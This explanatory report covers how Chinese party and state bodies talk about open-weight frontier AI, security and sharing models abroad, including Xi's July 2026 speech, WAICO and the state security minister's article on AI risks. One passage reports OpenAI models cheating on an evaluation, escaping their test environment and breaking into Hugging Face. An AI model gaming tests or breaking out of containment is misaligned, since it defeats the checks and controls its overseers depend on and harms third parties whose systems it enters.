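# Chinese government positions on frontier AI: openness, security and the release of models

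## Who speaks for China on frontier AI, and what do the key words mean?

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba build some of the most capable artificial intelligence models in the world, and they give many of them away as files that anyone can download. Developers outside China rely on these files. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) notes that Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on one of Alibaba's. The Chinese government praises this openness, but it also insists on security and control, and in October 2026 it published new draft export controls with entries on AI. No single official document settles how far the government will let companies publish frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

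Readers have to piece together the Chinese government's position on frontier AI from speeches, regulations, drafts and articles. These come from bodies with very different powers, and several of the terms they share have no exact English equivalent.

### Open weights and hosted services

A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. A developer can offer the model as a hosted service, keeping the file on its own machines and giving customers access through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). It can also publish the file, which gives the model open weights. Many models are available both ways. Moonshot, for example, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights eleven days later.

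The developer of a hosted model can add filters, fix a fault or switch the model off, and a regulator can order it to do so. Both lose this control over copies of the model once the weights are published. Cheung and Wang note that after people have modified the files and passed them along, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they went. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, holds more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, which would remain there even if Alibaba deleted its originals. A government that wants to stop a release of weights therefore has to act before publication.

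The strongest open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). This limits who can misuse such a model now, but the developer cannot recall it once it is released, and it may run on cheaper machines in a few years.

At least one Chinese company distinguishes between hosted service and open weights in its own procedures. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek published a twelve-page risk policy on 3 December 2026 that requires separate approvals for the two. The policy is a company rule, not a state one.

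### The bodies and what they can decide

In China the Communist Party stands above the state, and ministries carry out a line set by the party's leadership. That leadership, usually called "the party centre", is made up of Xi Jinping, the general secretary, at the top, with the Politburo and the Central Committee. Xi could presumably end open releases with one instruction, but his public statements on AI tend to be general and their effect indirect. Sheehan (2026) writes in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* that people across the system use these statements to advance their own goals, in regulatory fights and even in grant applications, and that many of the words remain open to interpretation.

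Two party commissions, both chaired by Xi, coordinate the ministries on security and on the internet. The Central National Security Commission dates from the winter of 2013–14, and Sinopsis' *Safeguarding socialism* recounts the January 2014 announcement that named Xi as its chair. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Preparing China's National Security Strategy for the New Era* lists the commission's tasks as writing and carrying out a national security strategy, setting guidelines for security work, promoting security legislation and studying major problems. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission sets internet policy, and its office is also the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

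The CAC has the most direct control over AI companies, because a developer must pass its security review and register before offering an AI service to the Chinese public. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes the CAC as the lead body on AI controls and standards, and places it directly under the party's Central Propaganda Department. The CAC formally reports to the cyberspace commission, but the link to propaganda fits its long experience in censorship.

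The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service. It reports to the party's top political-legal body (Martin 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). It can investigate spying and leaks and issue warnings, but the CAC licenses AI services. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and can act against crimes committed with AI. Its work is part of what Trevaskes and Lin (2024), in *Integrating Stability Maintenance into Comprehensive Governance*, call a "behemoth" of policing, surveillance and social governance whose main task is political security. Below, "the security bodies" means these two ministries, the CAC and the party commissions above them.

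Separate institutions handle economic and diplomatic policy. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers export controls, and can ban the transfer abroad of technologies in the export catalogue or require a licence for it. This could matter a great deal for model weights, which cross a border when someone abroad downloads them. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and issues ethical norms. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planner, drafts the five-year plans and steers investment. In July 2026 it published an eight-point plan for international AI cooperation. The foreign ministry negotiates and makes promises abroad, but has no authority of its own over what developers may launch in China.

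These remits overlap. Seven agencies signed the 2023 rules on generative AI, including the CAC, the NDRC, the science ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. There is also rivalry, and Sheehan points to the two big conferences as an example. The CAC has run the World Internet Conference from the start, while the World AI Conference belongs to the city of Shanghai, with the foreign ministry handling the international side. In Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026), a podcast recorded in Beijing after that year's AI conference, two long-time observers of Chinese technology policy treated it as unsettled whether the CAC, the NDRC or some new body is responsible for AI safety. A statement from one of these institutions is therefore weak evidence of another's position.

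### Safety, control and openness in Chinese

English separates safety, roughly the absence of accidental harm, from security, roughly protection against enemies. Chinese has one word for both, *anquan* (安全). It appears in the names of both the Ministry of State Security and the AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of official guidelines on AI risk. Official English versions switch between the two translations, though "not always in a super logical way", according to Sheehan.

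The word *anquan* is also broad. Xi's *A Holistic View of National Security* (2021), the official English version of a speech of April 2014, lists eleven kinds of security, from political, military and cultural to ecological and nuclear, and makes political security the fundamental task. A Chinese regulator's use of AI *anquan* may therefore cover a chatbot's answer about the party's history as easily as its help with a cyberattack. Sheehan gives the example of China's first technical document on "emergency response" for generative AI, which deals mainly with harmful content, and then with data, cybersecurity and tampering with models, although the phrase suggests a plan for AI that escapes human control.

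*Anquan* can be a code word for censorship, but it has other meanings too. China's AI safety community has moved from worrying about bias and deepfakes to worrying about weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, according to the notes to the Sinica episode. Readers have to judge the meaning from context each time, and sometimes the context does not make it clear.

"Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) has a similar history. Sheehan writes that officials in the 2010s used it for a vague idea of state control over the AI supply chain. Explicit references to human control over AI appeared in the early 2020s, and the word has since gained an industrial meaning too. In DigiChina's *Forum* of July 2026, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that it can also mean cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. So "loss of control" can refer to AI escaping human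 direction in some passages and to misuse or social disorder in others.

Chinese officials use two words for openness. *Kaiyuan* (开源) means open source, which is strictly a software term, but in today's AI debate it usually refers to models with open weights, whose training data may still be secret. *Kaifang* (开放) means openness in general, and officials apply it to many things, above all trade and investment. The two often appear together, as when Xi called in July 2026 for the world to encourage both. Webster traces the pairing to the national AI plan of 2017, whose drafters could not have had large language models in mind. A promise of *kaifang* alone is not a commitment to publish any model, and even a promise of *kaiyuan* may not cover the best models.

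### Development and security

Almost every Chinese text on AI repeats the formula that the state must pursue development and security together and give up neither for the other. The formula goes back to Xi's April 2014 speech to the first meeting of the National Security Commission, where he said that security rests on development and is also its "precondition", in Webster's translation.

This departed from the slogan Deng Xiaoping had used to rally the party in 1992, that development is the fixed principle, which officials had acted on for three decades. In "Security Is a Prerequisite for Development", a 2022 study in the *Journal of Contemporary China*, Howard Wang, a China specialist at the research organisation RAND, found that the party was still building a consensus around the new language between 2014 and 2019, and that the 2014 speeches did not announce a collective decision.

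According to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Integrating Development and Security, Consolidating a Protective Barrier Around the State*, which draws heavily on the study, the new slogans appeared for several years only in security documents, or in the security chapters of broader ones such as the report to the 2017 Party Congress. The 2016 five-year plan kept the old wording, which made development the "first priority", and so did many officials who managed the economy. Xi also returned to the growth slogans in several major speeches. The new slogans spread faster from 2018. A plenum of the Central Committee endorsed the phrase "integrate development and security" in 2020, and the 2021 five-year plan gave it its own section. The Center suggests that adoption sped up because Xi had had more time to replace officials who had risen under other leaders, and because slower growth and the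 trade war with the United States had weakened the case for putting growth above all else.

The security services gained from the change and helped to explain it. Chen Wenqing, then head of the MSS, wrote in the *People's Daily* on 31 December 2020 that development and security were like the two wheels of a cart. Chen also repeated that development was the party's top priority. The Center's editors consider the article partly self-serving because it gave security officials a place in economic planning.

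The formula passed from party doctrine into law. Under the generative AI rules of July 2023, which also set the conditions for launching a public service, the state is to maintain "equal emphasis on development and security". The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* includes the same phrase among its principles, followed immediately by a call to "prioritize the innovative development of AI". In October 2025, the Central Committee's plenum made "ensuring both development and security" a principle for the whole 2026–30 plan, according to China Daily (2025).

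Translation can hide the formula. In the official English version of the July 2026 speech, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". The Chinese phrase Sheehan supplies for this passage is the stock one, which gives equal weight to development and *anquan*, a balance the English omits.

Interpretations differ on how much the call for balance decides. *For Xi Jinping, the Economy Is No Longer the Priority*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that security now comes first and the economy must serve it. This seems to go further than the texts do, at least for AI, where the call for balance appears alongside a call to prioritise innovation. Webster's reading is more cautious. He sees a government that knows the two aims can conflict, insists on having both, and has not yet decided how to balance them on open models. That fits the argument of Wang (2025),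 in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, that many such fixed phrases (*tifa*) resolve a contradiction between two priorities simply by insisting that the party must integrate both. An official who wants to publish a model and one who wants to withhold it can therefore cite the formula equally well.

### What kinds of text there are

The table runs from the most to the least binding.

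| Kind of text | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law or regulation in force | Binds companies; agencies can punish breaches | The generative AI rules of 2023 |
| Draft rule | Binds nobody yet; an agency can still change or drop it | The draft export catalogue of October 2026 |
| Official guidance | Gives advice; ignoring it breaks no law | The AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Leader's speech | Has no legal force, but officials must follow its line | Xi at the World AI Conference, July 2026 |
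| Minister's signed article | Gives one powerful official's view | State security minister Chen Yixin in the CAC's journal, September 2026 |
| State media commentary | Explains or promotes an idea to the public | Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account of the broadcaster CCTV, July 2026 |
| Scholar's proposal | Has no official standing | The Model Law on Artificial Intelligence |
| Anonymous press report | Offers no official text to check | Press accounts of closed meetings between officials and companies |

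Some titles mislead readers about a document's legal status. The Model Law on Artificial Intelligence is a proposal by experts, not a bill. Cheung and Wang explain that it came out of a research project at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, without a request from the legislature, and has always been labelled "expert draft for suggestions". The governance framework is official, but Martin stresses that it is guidance, not law. Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats the framework's second version, from September 2025, as a guide to how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risk, which is narrower than government policy.

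A statement can also carry political weight without legal force. A speech by Xi binds no company, but no ministry would write a rule that contradicted it. Howard Wang ranks party texts by how many leaders had to agree to them. Party Congress reports, five-year plans and plenum communiqués come first because they result from a long process of consensus. Editorials in the *People's Daily* carry the Central Committee's approval. An article that an official signs with their own name is only "semi-authoritative" and may represent one of several views inside the party. By that standard, Chen Wenqing's 2020 article carried considerable weight because it explained a phrase that a plenum had just endorsed. A minister who raises a new worry about AI may be speaking for only one ministry.

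The ranking also helps test analysts' claims. In August 2026 Cheung and Wang concluded that Beijing was converging on "tiered governance", with light rules for ordinary models and a ban on publishing the weights of the most sensitive ones. Their evidence came from law professors, the CCTV account and a Reuters report that MOFCOM had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. All of these sources belong in the bottom three rows, and Cheung and Wang acknowledged that the idea had not yet reached legislation.

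## What do Chinese leaders promise on openness and shared benefit?

Chinese leaders have praised open-source AI in much the same words since 2017. They encourage and support it, and invite other countries to help build it. They have not promised that Chinese companies will keep publishing the weights of their best models, and they nearly always mention security in the same text.

### From the 2017 plan to "AI Plus"

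The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to the New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, in which the State Council, China's cabinet, told ministries and provinces how to build up an AI industry. The phrase predates current questions about releasing model weights. Webster writes that at the time it suggested a broad idea of developing software in the open and sharing advances across sectors.

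Xi presented the theme to other governments in October 2023 with the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles. It has a single line encouraging open-source AI, Sheehan notes, and a sharper one against countries "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", by which Xi plainly meant the United States. Cheung and Wang point to its call to help developing countries narrow the gap in both AI and the capacity to govern it. The formula on giving development and security equal weight comes near the top of the Chinese text, which China (2025) submitted to a United Nations commission two years later. The same sentence uses the word "open" to describe the governance arrangements that countries should build together, not the technology.

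Premier Li Qiang unveiled the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". Under the fifth of its thirteen points, on open source, countries should build cross-border open-source communities and secure platforms for them, make products compatible with one another, and share technical and API documentation. The list does not include model weights. Customers need API documentation to use a hosted service, so a company could follow much of this point while keeping every model on its own servers.

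The fifth point ends with a call to "enable the open flow of non-sensitive technology resources". The plan does not define "non-sensitive", so a government that later wanted to hold back a powerful model could call it sensitive and still comply with the plan. The same point includes safety guidelines for open-source communities, and the tenth, on AI safety, proposes "categorized and tiered management approaches". An official Chinese text therefore already included the idea of treating some AI more strictly than the rest a year before analysts began to describe a tiered policy on weights, although the drafters did not apply it to weights.

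A month later, China's State Council issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually known as the "AI Plus" opinions, instructing provinces and ministries to spread AI through the whole economy. It wants smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. In the chapter on global cooperation, the State Council tells officials to "push for AI technologies to be open-source and accessible" and to help countries of the Global South build their own capabilities.

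The chapter on domestic support is more practical. Officials are to promote the pooling and opening of "models, tools, and datasets", which comes closer to covering model weights than anything in the plan for foreigners. They are also to set up ways to evaluate and reward contributions to open-source AI, and to encourage universities to count these contributions towards students' credits and in staff assessments. These incentives are mostly for academics, and they don't penalize companies that keep their models closed. Three points later, the chapter returns to security, risk warnings, emergency response and "categorized and graded management".

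### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time in 2026. His keynote, which the government published in Chinese and English as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026), is his most detailed discussion of AI to date. In DigiChina's forum, Rebecca Arcesati writes that Xi's richest earlier remarks came at Politburo study sessions, of which outsiders saw only summaries, whereas this time he was addressing "both the nation and the world". Xi began by crediting young scholars in New Hampshire with proposing the idea of AI in 1956. Sheehan was a little surprised to hear a reference to the United States in the first sentence, and doubts that Xi would have included it if relations had been more openly hostile.

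Xi then set out four views on what all countries should do. In the first, on openness and "win-win" development, he called on them to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He said nothing else about open source in the speech. The rest of the paragraph is about upgrading old industries, growing new ones and planning for future ones. The official translators render *yao* (要), the word that opens the Chinese sentence, as "should", while Webster uses the firmer "must". Both versions call on countries only to encourage open source.

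Xi turned to risk immediately afterwards. Under the second view, countries should make AI "secure and controllable" and put in place laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that it is "always under human control". Sheehan traces that last phrase to ethical norms that experts advising the science ministry issued in 2021. Xi also used a newer pairing, "inherent and secondary risks". Inherent risks come from flaws in models and training data. Secondary risks arise when people use or misuse the technology, and a 2025 official framework includes catastrophic risks among them. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, finds the early placement of risk significant, because leaders used to mention safety dutifully near the end of their remarks. Lu connects the change to the progress of Chinese models towards the frontier.

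The second view ends with a call for countries to jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Sheehan calls this a not too subtle dig at the United States. Foreign governments could now raise the same objection against China, which has drafted its own AI export controls.

In the third view, on "mutual learning between civilizations", Xi said that AI should not erode the diversity of the world's cultures. Sheehan says such language "often falls on deaf ears" in Washington but addresses a real concern in many countries, especially small ones. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts how far Beijing would honour this principle. Taiwan is developing a language model based on its own government data, the languages of its ethnic minorities and traditional characters, and she finds it hard to imagine Beijing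 supporting that.

In his fourth view, on governance, Xi asked for a framework built on consensus with an important role for the United Nations, and for help to the Global South so that AI does not create a "new historical injustice". The phrase echoes the party's account of how China missed the industrial revolution and fell prey to foreign powers.

After the four views, Xi said what China itself would do. Over five years it "will provide" developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminars. It will develop centres for AI applications with six international groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and BRICS, the bloc that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. It will also bring an AI weather-warning system called MAZU to 30 countries. These are the firmest commitments in the speech, and none of them involves publishing a model. Sheehan reads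 the 5,000 as people, not courses, which could make the training programme very modest. Sheehan also suspects that China will follow through less than it did on the Belt and Road, its overseas infrastructure drive, because its economy is weaker and government revenue is shrinking.

The closing passage has drawn as much attention as the line on open source. Xi quoted an old saying, "a man of wisdom adapts to changes", and called for constantly refined measures "to forestall loss of control". In a more literal translation, the faster AI advances, the more promptly the measures against loss of control must improve. Arcesati identifies this as Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. In January, Xi had used the term at a Politburo session about future technologies in general.

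Sheehan thinks the old saying may mean that this is the plan for now and could change if the technology does, though he admits he could be over-reading it. He would have expected a warmer endorsement if Beijing were fully committed to open source, because open models are China's best selling point abroad and much of the speech was a pitch to foreign countries. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, another DigiChina contributor, gives more weight to Xi's decision to repeat the line at all when people were speculating that Chinese companies would soon have to stop open-sourcing their models. She concludes that Xi "isn't ready to walk away from open source just yet", but also expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Both readings fit the text. Xi did not connect the passage on loss of control to open source, so anyone who treats it as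 a warning about open weights is making an inference. But he did choose to leave himself room to change course.

### What the wording commits anyone to

On the day of the speech, the state planner (the NDRC) and other departments published their own Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists its eight initiatives, which cover data, computing power, open-source ecosystems, applications, talent, rules and standards, safety governance and AI for the common good. According to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), the planners encourage countries to build open-source communities together and want the resulting ecosystem to be "open, inclusive, secure, and well-governed". As in the speech, the firmer wording is used for other measures. LexisNexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and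 Development Released* (2026), a short legal summary, says China "will" deepen cooperation, set up industrial platforms, support training in developing countries and promote AI applications.

| Text | Audience | Verbs used about open source | Closest it comes to a duty to publish weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 | Chinese ministries and provinces | Advocate | None |
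| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Other governments | Encourage | None |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | "All parties", from governments to companies and citizens | "We need to" build, promote, enable | Open flow of "non-sensitive" resources |
| "AI Plus" opinions, 2025 | Chinese ministries and provinces | Support, promote, push for | Officials must promote open models; companies have no duty |
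| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Foreign leaders, business, Chinese officials | Encourage | None |
| NDRC action plan, July 2026 | Other countries | Encourage, foster | None |

Of the six, only the two State Council documents contain orders, and those orders are addressed to officials. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, as Cheung and Wang note, and this doesn't violate any of the six. A regulator who stopped a release on security grounds could also quote most of them in support. The verbs are mild enough for officials with very different jobs to use, and the minister of state security has used the same language.

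The repetition is still useful, because a manager at Moonshot or Alibaba who wanted to publish a model in the summer of 2026 could cite a line the leader had just spoken. Moonshot uploaded the weights of Kimi K3 ten days after the speech.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The promise of shared benefit now has an institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, in a speech that warned of an emerging AI "monopoly". On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows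 the purposes of the UN Charter and is meant to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

WAICO's founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa, Ethiopia, Kenya and Serbia. Eight more countries, among them Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, gives the full list in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The list doesn't include India or any member of the G7 or the European Union. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, and adds that most have limited technological capabilities.

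China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first to approve it, and the number of founding members had by then risen to 38, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

Any state may join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. A council of members makes decisions and a secretariat carries them out. SESEC describes three kinds of work for the organisation: helping members build capacity through training, exchanges and joint research; matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, which includes encouraging members to build open-source ecosystems together; and supporting the United Nations in closing the gap between rich and poor countries. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization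 Established* (2026), from a body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, adds harmonising technical standards to this list.

Cheung and Wang compare it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded about a decade earlier to lend to developing countries before anyone else made a similar offer. They think the main offer this time is access to models, which China has already provided. The comparison is useful but limited, because countries have to join a bank's scheme to get its loans, whereas anyone can download open weights. Singapore, for example, built a national model on Alibaba's Qwen though it is not on SESEC's list. Membership would matter more if Beijing restricted its best models and shared them only with partners, but neither the foreign ministry nor SESEC mentions such an arrangement.

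Outside observers mostly see a geopolitical project. Caixin Global (2026) stresses that the organisation operates outside the UN system, although Chinese officials were careful to present it as support for the UN. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Fortune (2026) that the organisation can be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, a framework in which the United States and its allies cooperate on AI supply chains. China and the United States have separately agreed to hold talks on AI. Schaefer thinks Beijing is betting that developing countries, priced out of the best American models and wary of institutions they did not build, will be attracted to an alternative in Shanghai. China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies have not gone especially well. Schaefer considers this offer better than most, but wants to see a broader range of countries sign before calling it a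 success.

The NDRC plan may be the better guide to what members will get in the near future. It does not name the organisation, but Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list".

### The case for sharing

The Chinese argument for sharing AI starts from the fact that most countries have no frontier AI laboratory and little prospect of one. If a few American companies own the best models, these countries must rent access on the companies' terms or go without. Xi described AI as an asset that "encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom", which implies that the benefits belong to more people than the firms that trained the models. The argument is stronger because copying a frontier model costs almost nothing, even though training one is very expensive. Withholding a trained model from a poor country therefore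 deprives that country and saves almost no money.

A closed supplier can also raise its prices, change the product or cut off service. At a roundtable that China's Supreme People's Court convened in May 2026, Gu Lingyun of Peking University described open weights as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty. Chinese scholars make this argument about China's dependence on American models, but a ministry in Kenya or Indonesia could make it about any foreign supplier. Holding the weights gives the ministry some protection against a Chinese supplier too.

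The objection to monopoly has support outside China. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing, told the conference that governing AI cannot be left to a handful of countries or companies. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In China, Fudan University scholar Jiang (2026) argues in *解读完善全球人工智能治理体系的重要路径*, an article on how to improve global AI governance, that AI should be a public resource for common development rather than an instrument of competition and monopoly for a few countries, and that open source is an important way to achieve this. Jiang, too, gives equal weight to development and security.

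Chinese commentators found an example of the benefits of open models in July 2026, after OpenAI models that were trying to cheat on an evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *中国AI为全球网络安全架桥铺路* (Gao, 2026), a state-media commentary on Chinese AI and global cybersecurity, reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with leading closed American models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack code. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese firm Zhipu, on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 records within hours. The commentary concludes that Chinese open models tear down the walls that American firms build.

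Zhu Youping, a researcher at China's State Information Center, explains in the commentary that GLM-5.2 could handle the malicious code partly because it lacked excessive guardrails. The example supports the argument but also weakens it, because an attacker would value the same quality.

Chinese open-source models are in demand. An official at the industry ministry put their global downloads at more than ten billion, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). Download counts include repeated and automated downloads, so this figure does not show how many people use the models. Cheung and Wang also find that Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads during 2025 and spread quickly in Africa and Latin America.

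Model weights alone help a poor country less than Chinese leaders imply in their speeches, because it may not be able to afford the hardware to run the strongest models. The NDRC planners seem to know this, since computing power is one of their eight initiatives. But China is short of advanced chips itself, and DeepSeek's founder told investors in May 2026 that it has five percent of America's computing power. Another difficulty, Costigan argues, is that China's economic weight makes Beijing's claim to be a fellow developing country harder to believe every year.

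### Technology that carries rules

Xi and the ministries describe openness as a gift. Zhang Huibin, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, is more explicit about what China gets in return. In June 2026, he and Xu Lei published an article on regulating open weights, which Cheung and Wang quote at length. Zhang treats high-performance open models as a "digital public good" and expects countries that adopt them to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them. Zhang and Xu call this "using technology to carry rules", and consider it more sustainable and persuasive than exporting rules alone.

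Zhang's mechanism is plausible, at least for technical standards. A team that builds on a Chinese model also adopts its file formats, its software tools and the tests its makers use to measure quality. Engineers learn the system, later projects reuse it, and switching becomes harder. Some political content may spread the same way, since Webster notes that Chinese models have a degree of political discipline built into their weights. Official plans also include both openness and standards. One of the NDRC's eight initiatives would set up mechanisms for aligning AI standards between countries, according to Fudan University. Schaefer similarly describes the popularity of Chinese open models as a rare chance to "cultivate global dependency" on Chinese technology.

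It is harder to see how governance norms would follow. Owners of open weights can retrain them, remove the political discipline and apply their own rules, and this freedom is much of the models' appeal. Singapore's government uses Qwen, but that does not show it has adopted any Chinese rules. Zhang is also a scholar with no official role, so the article is not proof that the leadership has this aim. Such an aim would be hard to reconcile with Xi's third view, that AI must not erode the distinctiveness of other countries' cultures. SESEC leaves open whether the new organisation will lead to "genuine pluralism or de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards", and the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance in August 2026.

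## What do the state security ministry and the cyberspace regulator say about frontier AI?

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a signed article on AI in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's journal. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) calls it a rare official article. Chen lists six dangers and names two American models. He does not list Chinese companies publishing model weights as a danger.

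Chen's article came out during a fortnight of official announcements on AI. On 1 September, a CAC official presented five AI risks at a press conference. On 14 September, Martin reports, the CAC released a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework at the opening of National Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. On the day Chen's article appeared, according to a Caixin headline, Xi made five proposals for cooperation among the BRICS countries, including one on open-source and inclusive AI. With Xi promoting open-source AI that weekend, Chen could not easily have attacked it, whatever his ministry thinks of it.

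### The guidance Chen takes from Xi

Chen opens with eight points of guidance, which he presents as a summary of Xi's statements on governing AI since the 2012 party congress (translated in Cowhig 2026, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). He calls AI a strategic technology whose effects spill over into other fields, and says the state should therefore treat it as a strategic industry and build it into national development. He calls for self-reliance, a focus on applications and nationwide mobilisation of resources. He also says AI should serve the well-being of all humanity and help with everyday problems in areas such as education and healthcare.

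Chen says innovation should be "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". Read literally, this means companies can release models once they meet a minimum standard of security. But Chen doesn't say what that standard is, and an official could set it high enough to stop any release.

The guidance is weak evidence of what the MSS itself wants, because any minister writing about AI would have to repeat Xi's line. The risks Chen lists are better evidence, since he presumably had more freedom to choose their order and the examples.

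### Six risks, with politics first

Chen puts political security first. He writes that by June 2026, AI products had more than 500 million users in China and were processing over 140 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) a day. He says "hostile forces" can use deepfakes, machine-written text and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. In the Chinese text of the six risks, carried by the financial site JRJ, he calls this public-opinion and cognitive warfare against China.

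The order fits the party doctrine that political security is the fundamental task. A model's country of origin hardly matters for this danger, because someone who wanted to flood Chinese social media with rumours could run a Chinese open model on their own computers, where no company would see what they were doing. Chen blames the people who spread the rumours and does not distinguish between open and closed models.

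Two of the other risks Chen describes, in social governance and warfare, have little to do with who may publish a model. In social governance, he worries about opaque algorithms, poisoned data, abuse of personal information and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible. He admits that laws and ethical norms often lag behind. In warfare, he expects the side with the more precise algorithms to gain the initiative. His example is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which he says AI merged intelligence, identified targets and helped commanders decide.

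The remaining three, cyberattack, espionage and foreign monopoly, do bear on the release of models.

### Why Chen names Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber

Chen sees two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as marking a new stage in which AI finds software flaws and helps write malware much faster than before. In Martin's translation, he describes this stage as "vulnerability industrialization, fully automated attack and defense, and AI versus AI".

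According to Chen, some countries and organisations can now find many flaws quickly, link them automatically into a path through a network, and carry out a complex intrusion. Attackers need less skill and money than before. He thinks this poses a serious risk to China's critical information infrastructure, the systems behind services such as power, finance, communications and transport.

Chinese officials feared this before either model existed. A commentary in the CAC's journal cites the Asian Winter Games in Harbin in February 2025, when China's computer virus response centre counted more than 270,000 attacks from abroad on the event's systems in twenty days. Chen argues that AI could make such attacks cheaper and more effective. He does not accuse anyone of using either model against China, and Stan notes that he gives no example of an attack.

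Chen gives only the models' capabilities as his reason for naming them, but access probably matters too. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, says China publicly champions open AI but privately fears one closed American model it cannot access. Without access, Chinese defenders cannot run the model on their own networks to learn which flaws it would find first. Shen (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption?*, reports that in June Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone. Zhou speaks for an industry that would profit from building a Chinese equivalent, so his statement is not evidence of government policy.

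Western governments share much of Chen's worry. Martin reports that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months. Days before Chen's article, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Chen did not discuss China's own offensive use of AI.

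Chen also names no Chinese model among the six risks. Yet in June the Taiwanese site TechNews, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, had reported that Chinese AI matched Mythos in some cybersecurity settings, and that researchers pointed to a new model from Zhipu, the maker of GLM-5.2. If a model makes attacks easier, publishing its weights makes them easier for everyone who can run it, including the hostile forces in Chen's first warning. Chen does not draw this conclusion. He may think Chinese models are less dangerous, or he may not want to publicly criticise Chinese companies and the party's line on open source.

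### Closed ecosystems and "lobster" tools

On foreign monopoly, Chen accuses "relevant countries", plainly meaning the United States, of using their lead in theory, model design and computing power to hold others back in the name of national security. The methods he lists are entity lists (blacklists that restrict which foreign companies may buy a country's technology), technology controls, monopolies over industry standards, and "closed-source ecosystems".

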